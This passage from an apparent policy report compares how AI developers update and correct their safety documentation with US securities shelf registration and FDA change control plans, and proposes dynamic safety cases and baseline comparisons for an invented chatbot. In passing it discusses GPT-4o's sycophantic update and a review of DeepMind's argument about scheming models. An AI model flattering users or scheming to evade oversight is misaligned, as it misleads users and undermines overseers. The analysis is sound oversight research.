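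The finding does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The lab wrote only that no other summary "seems to be available", and one may have existed elsewhere. The three models might also share a pre-training run, in which case the Commission could regard them as versions of one model and accept one summary, but that summary should make clear that it covers all three. If they are separate models, two summaries were missing. The rule for similarly safe models would not excuse this, because it reduces only the work on systemic risk.

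The lab gave Luna's summary a C+ for transparency (67.76%) and a D+ for usefulness (47.52%). The summary lost points mainly for general statements where the official template encourages more detail. Its section on public data sources scored 7.69% for usefulness. So even if Luna's summary applied to Sol, it would have been little help to someone who wanted to know whether Sol was trained on a particular dataset.

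Two days after the evaluation, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT. The summary of 23 July predates that release, so readers cannot tell from its date alone whether it includes the data OpenAI used to train the August version of Luna. If the summary listed the versions it covers, as the Model Documentation Form does, readers could answer this question and the one about Sol and Terra.

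### How OpenAI's OECD report has aged

The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Companies answer standard questions about practices such as identifying risks, testing models and protecting data. Because the questions concern the organisation, one report can cover all its models.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025 and covers the second quarter of that year, which had only just begun. Much of it describes general practices, such as testing models at several stages, hiring outsiders to attack them, and monitoring them after release. OpenAI's descriptions were still broadly true when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but readers could not learn from them what OpenAI had tested on Astra.

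The more specific passages have aged faster. OpenAI lists "model autonomy" among the risks it tests for under its Preparedness Framework, but by the GPT-5.1 addendum in November 2025 it was rating models on AI self-improvement. It also mentions working with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025, two months before OpenAI filed the report. It says it "currently" bans political campaigning with its tools, which a later reader would have to check against the company's usage policies.

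OpenAI's examples from individual models have a different weakness because they go out of date. OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, examined GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. They worked on early snapshots, so their testing is weak evidence about the versions people were using a year later. OpenAI's organisation-wide report links to the GPT-4o and o1 system cards for details, so it also depends on release documents that were already going out of date.

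OpenAI acknowledged in its OECD report that a system's behaviour can change through fine-tuning, so "risk scores may need ongoing validation". Nine days later, it began rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. That rollout would not have required OpenAI to correct the report, because the report described how OpenAI tests its models in general and contained no claim about whether GPT-4o flattered its users.

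## Base documents and supplements in securities and medical-device regulation

Under the AI rules of the EU and California, the developer first decides whether a change is big enough to report. Two older US systems also rely on the company's judgement, but they define more exactly how new documents relate to old ones. Companies that sell shares and bonds can register once and add a short supplement for each sale. Makers of medical devices that use AI can have a list of future changes authorised along with the device.

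### How a shelf registration works

A US company that wants to sell securities to the public normally has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company, the securities and the risks. In a shelf registration, the company files a base prospectus for securities it may sell over the next few years. According to Mayer Brown's *What's the Deal?* (2020), this appeals to companies because a possible SEC review no longer delays each sale.

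| Document | What it covers | When the company writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Base prospectus | The company and the kinds of securities it may sell | At registration |
| Periodic reports | Accounts, business, risks and major events | Every quarter and year, and after major events |
| Prospectus supplement | Price, amount and other terms of one sale | At each sale |

The periodic reports become part of the prospectus through incorporation by reference. On Form S-3, the SEC's short registration form, the incorporated reports are the latest annual report, the reports filed since then, and those the company will file before the offering ends. A base prospectus from 2026 can therefore include an annual report written in 2028, without anyone editing the base. If two statements conflict, the SEC's Rule 412 gives priority to the later one.

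OpenAI's addenda had no such rule, so when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score on emotional reliance changed between documents, readers could not tell which figure to use.

The documents being referred to must also be reliable. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to the Registered Offering Framework* (2026), companies currently have to wait 12 months before they can use Form S-3, so a new user of the form already has a record of public reports. On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed removing the wait. In *The SEC's Proposal on Registered Offering Reform*, Juarez, Pinedo and colleagues write that the proposed reforms could be the most significant of their kind in over 20 years.

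### What the base may leave out

The SEC's Rule 430B, as published in LegalFix's *Prospectus in a registration statement after effective date*, lets a company leave out of a prospectus information that is "unknown or not reasonably available" to it. In 2026, for example, a company cannot know the interest rate on a bond it will sell in 2028. Some large, established companies can use an "automatic" shelf registration, which takes effect on filing, and may also leave out how they will sell the securities and whether the seller is the company or an existing shareholder. The SEC's proposal would let more companies omit such details, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Significant Reforms to Registered Offering Framework*.

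The SEC's staff apply these rules fact by fact. In one answer reproduced by PwC, they say a company registering shares for resale may sometimes omit the sellers' names but must still disclose the total number of shares. In another, also on PwC's site, they allow a company that plans to sell immediately to leave the terms for the supplement, even if it already knows them. The base document can omit these facts because the supplement is the designated place for them.

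### Amendments and expiry

Some changes need a formal amendment to the registration statement. Under Item 512 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company with a shelf registration promises to file one if new facts, alone or together, amount to a "fundamental change" in the information in that statement, or if its plan for selling the securities changes materially. A company using Form S-3 can usually make these updates in a periodic report or a prospectus supplement instead.

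A supplement cannot add a kind of security that the company never registered. A company with an automatic shelf can add one through an amendment, which takes effect on filing under Rule 462 (eCFR). Other companies need a new registration statement.

Once a prospectus has been in use for more than nine months, the U.S. Code's *Information required in prospectus* also requires its contents to be no more than 16 months old, as far as the company can reasonably update them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of prospectus used after nine months* lets the company drop information that newer information replaces.

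The registration itself lasts three years for most shelves of this kind, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delayed or continuous offering and sale of securities*. A company that files a replacement in time can keep selling under the old registration for up to 180 more days while it waits for the new one to take effect. Suppose a registration takes effect on 1 March 2026 with accounts up to 31 December 2025:

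| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | Nine months have passed, and the limit on old information is about to apply |
| 30 April 2027 | The 2025 accounts reach the 16-month limit, though the 2026 annual report should have replaced them by then |
| 1 March 2029 | The registration expires |
| 28 August 2029 | The extension ends, if the company needed it |

A company can move unsold securities, and the fees it paid for them, to the new registration. The new prospectus must include everything the rules require at that time, so the company can't simply carry over the old disclosures. It can still refer to other documents, but it has to check the whole prospectus again.

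### Who is liable for a false statement

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contained a material falsehood or misleading omission when it took effect. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors, officers who signed the statement, and the banks that underwrote the sale can defend themselves by showing they took reasonable care. Auditors are liable for the accounts they certified. A false statement in a report that the prospectus incorporates by reference counts as part of the prospectus.

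Each new sale also renews some of this liability. Under a 2005 SEC reform, a supplement becomes part of the registration statement, and the sale sets a new effective date for the company and its underwriters. A company that sells bonds in 2028 using a 2026 base prospectus therefore repeats its old statements, except where it has updated them. For directors, the date generally changes only with broader updates, such as an annual report.

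Carrying a statement forward in a system card does not have this legal effect. In November 2026, Anthropic made statements about automated research in a system card and in a stock market filing dated a day later. Investors could sue under Section 11 if the filing's statement proves materially false and was still in the registration statement when the registration took effect. Section 11 would not cover the system card's statement unless Anthropic made the card part of the registration.

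### The FDA's change control plans

In the US, a medical-device manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a device that improves through retraining, this could mean a submission for every important update. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan with the device, so the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

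The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the same three-part plan as in the FDA's December 2024 edition:

- **Description of Modifications:** a short list of specific changes, with how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get them.
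- **Modification Protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and install the update, including the scores the new version must reach.
- **Impact Assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and the effect of making them all.

The combined effect matters because changes that each look beneficial can do harm together, as OpenAI believed had happened with GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

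The protocol also guards against gradual decline. The FDA's 2024 text recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Ten small losses might each look harmless compared with the previous version, but the comparison with the original would show the total. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out.

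### Changes outside a plan

The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices:

| Device | Within the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on more smartphones with adequate cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
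| X-ray software that checks feeding tubes | Better detection and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

The ventilator example shows that a manufacturer must follow the agreed method when it makes a planned change. If it can't, it needs a new submission. A device that departs from its plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

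Manufacturers generally need authorisation to change the plan itself. The FDA recommends that they submit a summary of the differences and, where practicable, a marked-up copy. Anthropic, by contrast, could revise its rule on updates between Risk Reports without outside approval.

The EU's Code leaves open whether a model that received reduced treatment can serve as the reference for the next one. The FDA has a clear answer to the similar question for medical devices. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. Brown and Szewczyk explain that an updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

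### How users learn of an update

The FDA recommends that manufacturers state on the label that the device uses machine learning, has an authorised plan, and may change in performance, inputs or use. After an update, they should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. They should also explain how they will inform users, for example through new instructions or a version history. The label should not describe improvements the user's version does not yet have.

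Many devices carry a unique identifier on the label, and a new version or model needs a new identifier. OpenAI's product name did not distinguish between its two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether users will see the version number beside a result, whether they can decline an update, and whether the new version would give previous patients a meaningfully different result.

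### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version used only the scan. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air a person can breathe out. When any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) report that Imvaria made this update under its plan. They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF).

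| Measure | Minimum | Largest acceptable loss from version 1 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, the share of IPF cases found | Above 30% | 10 points | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, the share of other patients correctly ruled out | Above 80% | 10 points | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The 80% minimum is the stricter limit on specificity, because a 10-point fall would leave specificity at 76.6%. The permitted loss is the stricter limit on sensitivity, because a 10-point fall would leave sensitivity at 31.0%, still just above the minimum.

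Version 2 passed comfortably. Even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error, it lost only 1.2 points of sensitivity and 0.5 points of specificity. But it found 37 IPF cases compared with version 1's 34, too small a difference to show that it is better. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

Using the same patients made the comparison fair, but reusing one test set can favour software that happens to suit it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. People from Imvaria also co-wrote the paper, so an independent test on new patients would be stronger evidence.

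The public record of the plan is somewhat inconsistent. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say that the 10-point margin came from the plan's protocol and that version 2 had to meet the original device's targets. Innolitics' *Fibresolve* (2024), a summary of FDA data, confirms the 80% specificity target but describes the original sensitivity target as doing no worse than an expert panel. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tie the plan to the device's original authorisation of January 2024, whereas the FDA (2025) lists an authorised plan with a clearance of 7 November 2025.

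### What holds the documents together

| Feature | Shelf registration | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Test of which changes matter | A fundamental change in the registered information | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Expiry | Usually three years | No fixed date in the guidance |
| Rule for references | Specified reports join the prospectus, and later statements override earlier ones | A numbered plan links each change to its test method |
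| Outside authority | The SEC can review filings, and investors can sue | The FDA authorises the plan and can act on departures from it |

In both systems, the company first judges whether a change matters. This is tolerable because an outsider can challenge the judgement later, with serious consequences if it was wrong. Automatic shelf registration shows that the outsider need not approve each document in advance, provided that the documents are public and the company is liable for them.

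The FDA sets no expiry date, which is a weakness because patients and medical practice can change while the device stays within its plan. The FDA partly makes up for this by expecting manufacturers to monitor performance in real use, but a fixed date forces a review even when nobody has noticed a problem.

### Where the comparisons break down

The terms of a security are usually fixed when the company sells it. A bond sold with a fixed 5% interest rate still has that rate three years later, so its supplement stays accurate while the periodic reports cover changes at the company. But a model can change after the customer has started using it. An investor can read the supplement and decide not to buy, whereas a ChatGPT user may get an update without being asked.

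Financial reports are also easier to combine than AI test results, because companies prepare their accounts under common standards and outside auditors check the annual figures. AI developers choose their own tests and often revise them, so if the latest score replaced the older one, readers could not tell whether the model or the test had changed.

The FDA's system depends on a device having a stated use. In the patient-monitor example, retraining gives the model an unplanned ability to predict a crisis, and the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise it. Until then, the device can keep sounding the same alarm. A general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its output. Users can find and use a new ability that the developer has never advertised, and the developer may not know of it until someone runs the right test.

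A plan also protects only the qualities it measures. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o in early 2025 using its existing tests, the sycophantic update might well have passed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. Fibresolve's results can be checked against a correct diagnosis of IPF, but it is much harder to define a single score for whether a chatbot responds well to everyone who asks it for advice.

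Change control plans have limited reach even among medical devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), though the FDA did not issue its final guidance until that December. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to introduce the same mechanism in the EU, notes that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often cannot anticipate, when they apply, what changes they will make.

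Prior approval also takes time. The FDA received Imvaria's submission on 30 June 2025 and cleared it 130 days later. In 2026, Google published cards for four Gemini Flash models within 106 days. An authority that reviewed every major change to a general-purpose model would have to work much faster or make developers wait.

The device approach fits some safeguards better than it fits the model they protect. For example, OpenAI's classifier for photorealistic children in uploaded images has one defined task and measurable error rates. OpenAI could state in advance how many such images a retrained classifier must catch and how many false alarms it may raise. If the image generator gained a new ability, those limits would still apply to the classifier, but OpenAI would need new tests to check whether the classifier was still an adequate safeguard.

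## Which information can stand and which must be restated

A developer could set error limits for one classifier and keep them through several updates of the model behind it, but the claim that this classifier makes the whole product safe might no longer be true after the first update. Developers often put both kinds of statement in the same document, so readers have to work out which parts still hold.

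### The cases side by side

| Case | What separates general from specific | Update trigger | Carry-forward rule | Corrections | Observed failure or weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Version | System cards only for "big new launches" | None stated | Blog posts after the withdrawal | Release notes left out the new reward signal |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 addenda | Version | OpenAI's judgement | Safeguards "largely the same" | Scores changed without explanation | Four documents, but no prompt-injection result for GPT-5.2-Codex |
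| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Version, later also product | OpenAI's judgement | Scores similar to or below those of a tested model | Dated log, usually without old figures | Astra's tables did not say which GPT-5.6 Sol they meant |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Version | Fourfold effective compute or six months of fine-tuning | Small improvements, checked with automated tests | Footnotes, one with old and new figures | Base card stayed wrong for four more weeks |
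| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Calendar | Three to six months, with off-cycle updates | A system card can supply the analysis between reports | Next report looks back | Incomplete account of the biology classifiers in February |
| Google's Gemini documents | Subject | Test interval or jump in capability | Safety buffer below an alert threshold | Latest date only | Gemini 3.1 Pro's card relied on a report without its results |
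| EU Code | Subject, then version | Material change or six months | "Similarly safe or safer", one risk at a time | Log of how and why | Company decides what is material |
| California's SB 53 | Subject, then version | New or "substantially modified" model | None | No duty to revise a report | Key phrase undefined |
| US shelf registration | Individual sale | Fundamental change, or expiry after three years | Specified reports join the prospectus | Later statement prevails | Assumes that terms stay fixed after the sale |
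| FDA change control plan | Planned or unplanned change | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Tests against the original and latest versions | Label or version history describes updates | Covers only the qualities in the plan |

Dividing documents by version, date or subject is convenient but doesn't separate information by how long it stays true. OpenAI's cards put a test's description next to its score, although the description may hold for a year and the score only until the next retraining. Anthropic's Risk Reports combine threat explanations that could remain useful for years with risk ratings that changed within six months.

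Developers can decide which information to restate by asking what event would make it false. If retraining the model could make a statement false, the developer should restate it for each release. If only a decision by the company's board could make it false, it can stay in a standing document.

Corrections need a separate rule, because a wrong figure can remain in a base document after the developer has published the right one elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained a wrong cheating rate for Opus 4 until 2 September, four weeks after the Opus 4.1 addendum had corrected it. This happened even though the card has a detailed change log, which includes the replacement of a semicolon with a comma on 16 July.

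Anthropic's later logs are good models for wording a correction. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admits that it had wrongly described its training data for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had reported training only on the public training set, but had also used the public test set. Anthropic gives both versions in the log and explains that the reported scores came from other puzzles, which it had not trained on. A one-line entry for Claude Opus 4.8 replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget".

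### Sorting the information

| Information | Can it stand? | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Yes | A change in who decides or how |
| Threat models | With a version number and expiry date | An incident, a new ability or a new use |
| Thresholds | With a version number and expiry date | A revised framework |
| Evaluation methods | With a version number and expiry date | New questions, grading or settings |
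| Capability results | No, apart from limited carry-forward | New weights, tools or reasoning effort |
| Behavioural results | No | New weights or a new system prompt |
| Safeguard design | With a version number and expiry date | A redesign or a gap in coverage |
| Safeguard effectiveness | No | A change to either the safeguard or the model |
| Overall risk finding | No | A change in anything it relies on |

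Retraining a model does not change governance information, such as who may approve a release and how staff can report a breach. The general passages of OpenAI's OECD report were still broadly accurate 17 months later. Governance documents go out of date faster when developers add facts about current models, such as the safety level in Anthropic's 2025 policy. A release document should name the person or body that approved the release, but it does not need to explain the approval process again.

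### Threat models, thresholds and test methods

A threat model can be wrong even when no AI model has changed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and some awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

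The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to an important system and the ordinary checks failed. These were accidents, so they do not prove that a scheming model could do the same, but they weaken Google's premise that ordinary oversight stops everyone except the most skilled deceivers.

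Both incidents happened before Google wrote its argument, so a trigger based only on model changes would not have prompted anyone to consider them. An expiry date makes someone review the threat model even if the AI model has not changed. Twelve months would match how often the EU Code requires companies to assess their Frameworks, with an earlier review after a serious incident.

A threshold can also stay in a standing document, but readers can't interpret a rating without the edition of the threshold it was based on, as Google's CBRN ratings for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro showed. A threshold also needs defined terms. Google didn't define "severe harm" in its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Barrett and colleagues chose their own limits of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Another team using different limits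 could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Evaluation methods change more often. In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment and renamed its "violence" test "gore", explaining that the new name did not alter the test itself. Readers can tell from that note which series of scores was only renamed and which has ended.

A developer that changes its forecasting method too early may be unable to check its earlier forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. From the results, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. It had made similar forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed the method so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened in real use. Running the old method once more might have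 allowed the comparison.

Anthropic handled a similar change better in the Opus 4.1 addendum. It had updated its automated alignment test since launching Opus 4, so it ran the new version on both models. It warned readers not to rely on the absolute scores, which depended heavily on the scenarios, but considered the differences between models meaningful. Copying Opus 4's score from its original card would therefore have been misleading.

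### Capability and behavioural results

A capability result describes one snapshot of a model, run with particular tools and a particular reasoning effort. OpenAI ran its August capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the most that the models could do, but ran its safety tests at the lowest setting. If a later document repeated the scores without the settings, readers could easily compare scores measured under different conditions.

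Two averages can also cover different tests. OpenAI reported that the August version of Sol succeeded in 83.3% of its exercises on simulated networks, compared with 92.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. But Sol has no result for one of the 13 exercises. If OpenAI had counted all 13, Sol's rate would have been either 76.9% or 84.6%, depending on the missing result.

Old capability results can reasonably be carried forward to a limited extent when the scores were far below the threshold. Anthropic set two limits for its computational biology tests with help from outside partners. A model that scores below the lower limit clearly cannot do the task, and one that scores above the upper limit can. On four of the six tasks, Opus 4.1 and every other model compared scored below the lower limit. Scores on those tasks could have risen more without changing the conclusion than a score between the two limits could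 have.

This leeway shrinks over time. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google is working to give its models some of the abilities that would undermine its safety argument, because those abilities also make a product more useful. They recommend that the developer state in advance what behaviour would invalidate the argument. A developer that carries a capability result forward should therefore give an expiry date, confirm that the tools are the same, and run at least a smaller test on both versions.

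Behavioural results can less often be carried forward. A new reward signal can make a model much more sycophantic in one update, and a new system prompt can alter its behaviour without any training. OpenAI found Sol's decline on self-harm in August only because it reran the test. Developers can automate most of these tests, so repeating them costs little compared with running a trial with human participants.

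### Safeguards and the model behind them

A description of a safeguard can often stand, but figures for how well it works depend on the model. How strongly they depend on it varies with what the safeguard examines:

| What the safeguard examines | What retraining the model can do |
|---|---|
| The user's input, such as an uploaded photo | Error rates on the same inputs stay the same |
| The model's answers | Error rates can change because the model writes differently |
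| The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes | Error rates can change even if the answers look the same |

OpenAI's classifier for photorealistic children in uploaded images examines the input, so its error rates could have stayed valid when OpenAI retrained GPT-4o. In July 2026, OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. These classifiers read the model's internal activations, so they are much more closely tied to one snapshot, and the developer may need to retrain them when the weights change.

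An unchanged classifier can protect users less well after the model changes. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of harmful answers, and a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of malicious requests. Users then receive a harmful answer to 0.1% of those requests. If the developer retrains the model but not the classifier, and the model now gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the figure rises to 0.5%. If the model also phrases its answers in a way that lowers the block rate to 80%, the figure rises to 2%, which is 20 times the original.

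In its August update, OpenAI published new refusal scores for Sol and Luna but referred readers to the July card for the performance of its monitors. OpenAI had kept the same safeguards, so it could reasonably reuse their description. However, it needed to check the performance figures on the August models before reusing them, and it reported no such check. OpenAI trains its models and classifiers separately so that they are less likely to share weaknesses. This is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence of how well the monitors work on the new models' answers.

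A description of a safeguard can also be wrong from the start if it implies that the safeguard covers more than it does. Anthropic's classifiers worked, but they did not cover the contractor chats. A standing description should list the products and kinds of traffic the safeguard covers, and each release document should confirm the list still applies.

### The overall risk finding

The overall finding goes out of date most easily because it combines all the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Anthropic's most capable model. This comparison avoids a long analysis, but it makes the conclusion depend on Anthropic's analysis of a different model. If Anthropic revised that analysis, it would have to reconsider its conclusion about Opus 4.8 as well.

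A less capable model can pose a greater risk than a more capable one if its safeguards are weaker, which is why Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4 in its February Risk Report. A developer should therefore restate the overall finding for every release, even if only in a paragraph, and name the results and documents that support it.

### Dynamic safety cases

Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries record such dependencies more systematically in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which an argument connects each claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the method to frontier AI, explains that engineers are supposed to maintain the safety case from the start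 of development until they take the system out of service.

A dynamic safety case also links each claim to the current state of the system. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Denney and colleagues were the first to present the idea. They later counted events while a system was running and used the counts to update the probabilities in its safety case.

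In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues adapted dynamic safety cases to frontier AI. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal links claims to live measurements and partly automates revising the safety case. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for cybersecurity arguments.

Suppose a developer has an invented chatbot called Wren and claims that its overall risk is acceptable. That claim rests on several smaller ones:

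| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wren rarely answers harmful requests | Safe-response test | Snapshot, system prompt |
| The classifier blocks most of Wren's harmful answers | Classifier test on those answers | Snapshot, system prompt, classifier version |
| Wren cannot break into a well-defended network | Hacking tests | Snapshot, tools, reasoning effort |
| Staff notice large-scale misuse within a day | Monitoring drill | Monitoring software, staffing |

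If the developer retrains Wren, it has to recheck the first three claims but can keep the result of the monitoring drill. If it replaces the classifier, it has to recheck the second claim. If it adds a browser, it has to run new hacking tests.

A browser would also expose Wren to prompt injection, which none of the four claims covers. Links between existing claims and evidence can't reveal a missing claim. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) partly addresses this by connecting the safety case to an analysis of how the system could cause harm. When the system changes or an incident disproves an assumption, engineers revise that analysis first, then follow the links to the claims they need to change.

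Some claims take much less work to recheck than others. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) recommends estimating in advance how much work it would take to renew the evidence for each claim. After a change, engineers decide whether each affected claim needs a mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review. Software can rerun the easy checks, and people can concentrate on the claims where a mistake would be serious.

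Developers can also attach safety performance indicators to claims. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires these indicators. Each one compares a measurement from the product's life with a fixed limit. For example, Wren's developer might require that fewer than 0.5% of malicious requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. A higher rate would show that the claim about safe use is false, but a lower rate would not prove it true, because the indicator measures only part of the claim.

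Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest further indicators that check whether the first ones work. One would raise an alarm when a product causes harm even though no lower-level indicator has crossed its limit. GPT-4o's April 2025 update fits this description, because users encountered the flattery while OpenAI's tests looked good. The alarm would have come after the release, but it would have shown that a test was missing.

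Dynamic safety cases still need outside review. The six people who reviewed Google's safety case spent about four person-months on it over three months. At that pace, a similar team could not have reviewed a new safety case for each of Google's Flash models of 2026. The team might have kept up if Google had listed the claims that each update affected. To make such a list, a developer first has to define the system. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google's argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards.

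### How small losses add up

Lee and colleagues also propose a way to argue that a system is still acceptably safe after an update, in which the developer shows, among other things, that the new version is not significantly worse than the previous version or another system. OpenAI used a similar standard in August, calling models comparable if it found no statistically significant difference between them. A developer that compares each version only with its predecessor can approve a series of small declines that add up to a large one.

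Suppose Wren's developer tests each version on 1,000 independent prompts. Wren 1.0 responds safely to 97.0% of them. Each of the next five updates lowers the rate by 1.5 percentage points, so Wren 1.5 scores 89.5%. A simple statistic called z compares two versions:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two safe-response rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts. The part below the line estimates how much the difference would vary by chance. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the first update:

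z = (0.970 − 0.955) / √[(0.970 × 0.030)/1,000 + (0.955 × 0.045)/1,000] = 0.015 / 0.00849 ≈ 1.77

| Version | Safe responses | z against the previous version | z against Wren 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.0% | – | – |
| 1.1 | 95.5% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1.2 | 94.0% | 1.50 | 3.24 |
| 1.3 | 92.5% | 1.34 | 4.53 |
| 1.4 | 91.0% | 1.22 | 5.69 |
| 1.5 | 89.5% | 1.13 | 6.76 |

No version is significantly worse than the one before it, yet the number of unsafe responses rises from 30 per 1,000 prompts to 105. Each decline is also harder to detect than the last, because chance variation grows as the rate falls from 97% towards 50%. Comparing each version with Wren 1.0 reveals the problem at the second update. Repeated comparisons increase the risk of a false alarm, but Wren 1.2 would still fail under a stricter limit of 2.58, which allows for five tests.

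A larger test would also help, because with just over 3,000 prompts per version and the same rates, every step would be significant. A one-sided test, which checks only for a decline, has a limit of 1.645 and would flag Wren 1.1 but miss the next four steps.

Another option is to set a limit on acceptable loss, known as a non-inferiority margin, like the one for Fibresolve. An update passes if the unfavourable end of the margin of error stays within that limit. Lee and colleagues used a limit of 5% in a case study of software that scores bids for government contracts. With a 5-point limit and a one-sided 95% margin of error, every Wren update would pass when compared with its predecessor, because the largest plausible loss in a single step is about 3.7 points. The third update would fail when compared with Wren 1.0, because the plausible loss is 6.1 points.

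Supplements should still include the comparison with the previous version. If Wren rose from 97% to 99% and then fell back to 97%, a comparison with only the original would show no change, although the latest update had made it worse. Comparing it with the previous version also helps the developer find the cause of a decline.

To keep comparing new versions with the first one, the developer has to save the first snapshot and rerun it whenever the test changes. It can choose a new baseline after a full assessment, but it should publish the date of the switch and the old baseline's score. The formula assumes new prompts for each version. A developer that reuses the same prompts should compare the answers prompt by prompt, which usually makes small changes easier to detect.

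### A supplement for Wren 1.2

The invented supplement below covers the second update, the first at which the two comparisons disagree.

**Wren 1.2: Supplement 2 to the Wren 1.0 system card**

| Test | Wren 1.0 | Wren 1.1 | Wren 1.2 | Change from 1.1 | Change from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to 1,000 new prompts, classifier off | 97.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | Down 1.5 points, not significant (z = 1.50) | Down 3.0 points, significant (z = 3.24) |
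| Unsafe responses that the classifier missed | 3 of 30 | 5 of 45 | 8 of 60 | Too few to compare | Too few to compare |
| Hacking challenges solved | 11 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 12 of 40 | Similar | Similar |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | 8 March 2027, the day of release |
| Expires | 7 April 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model, tools, system prompt or classifier |
| Snapshot | wren-1.2-2027-03-01, the released version, used for all Wren 1.2 results above |
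| Products | Wren app. The API still uses Wren 1.1, so Supplement 1 remains in force there |
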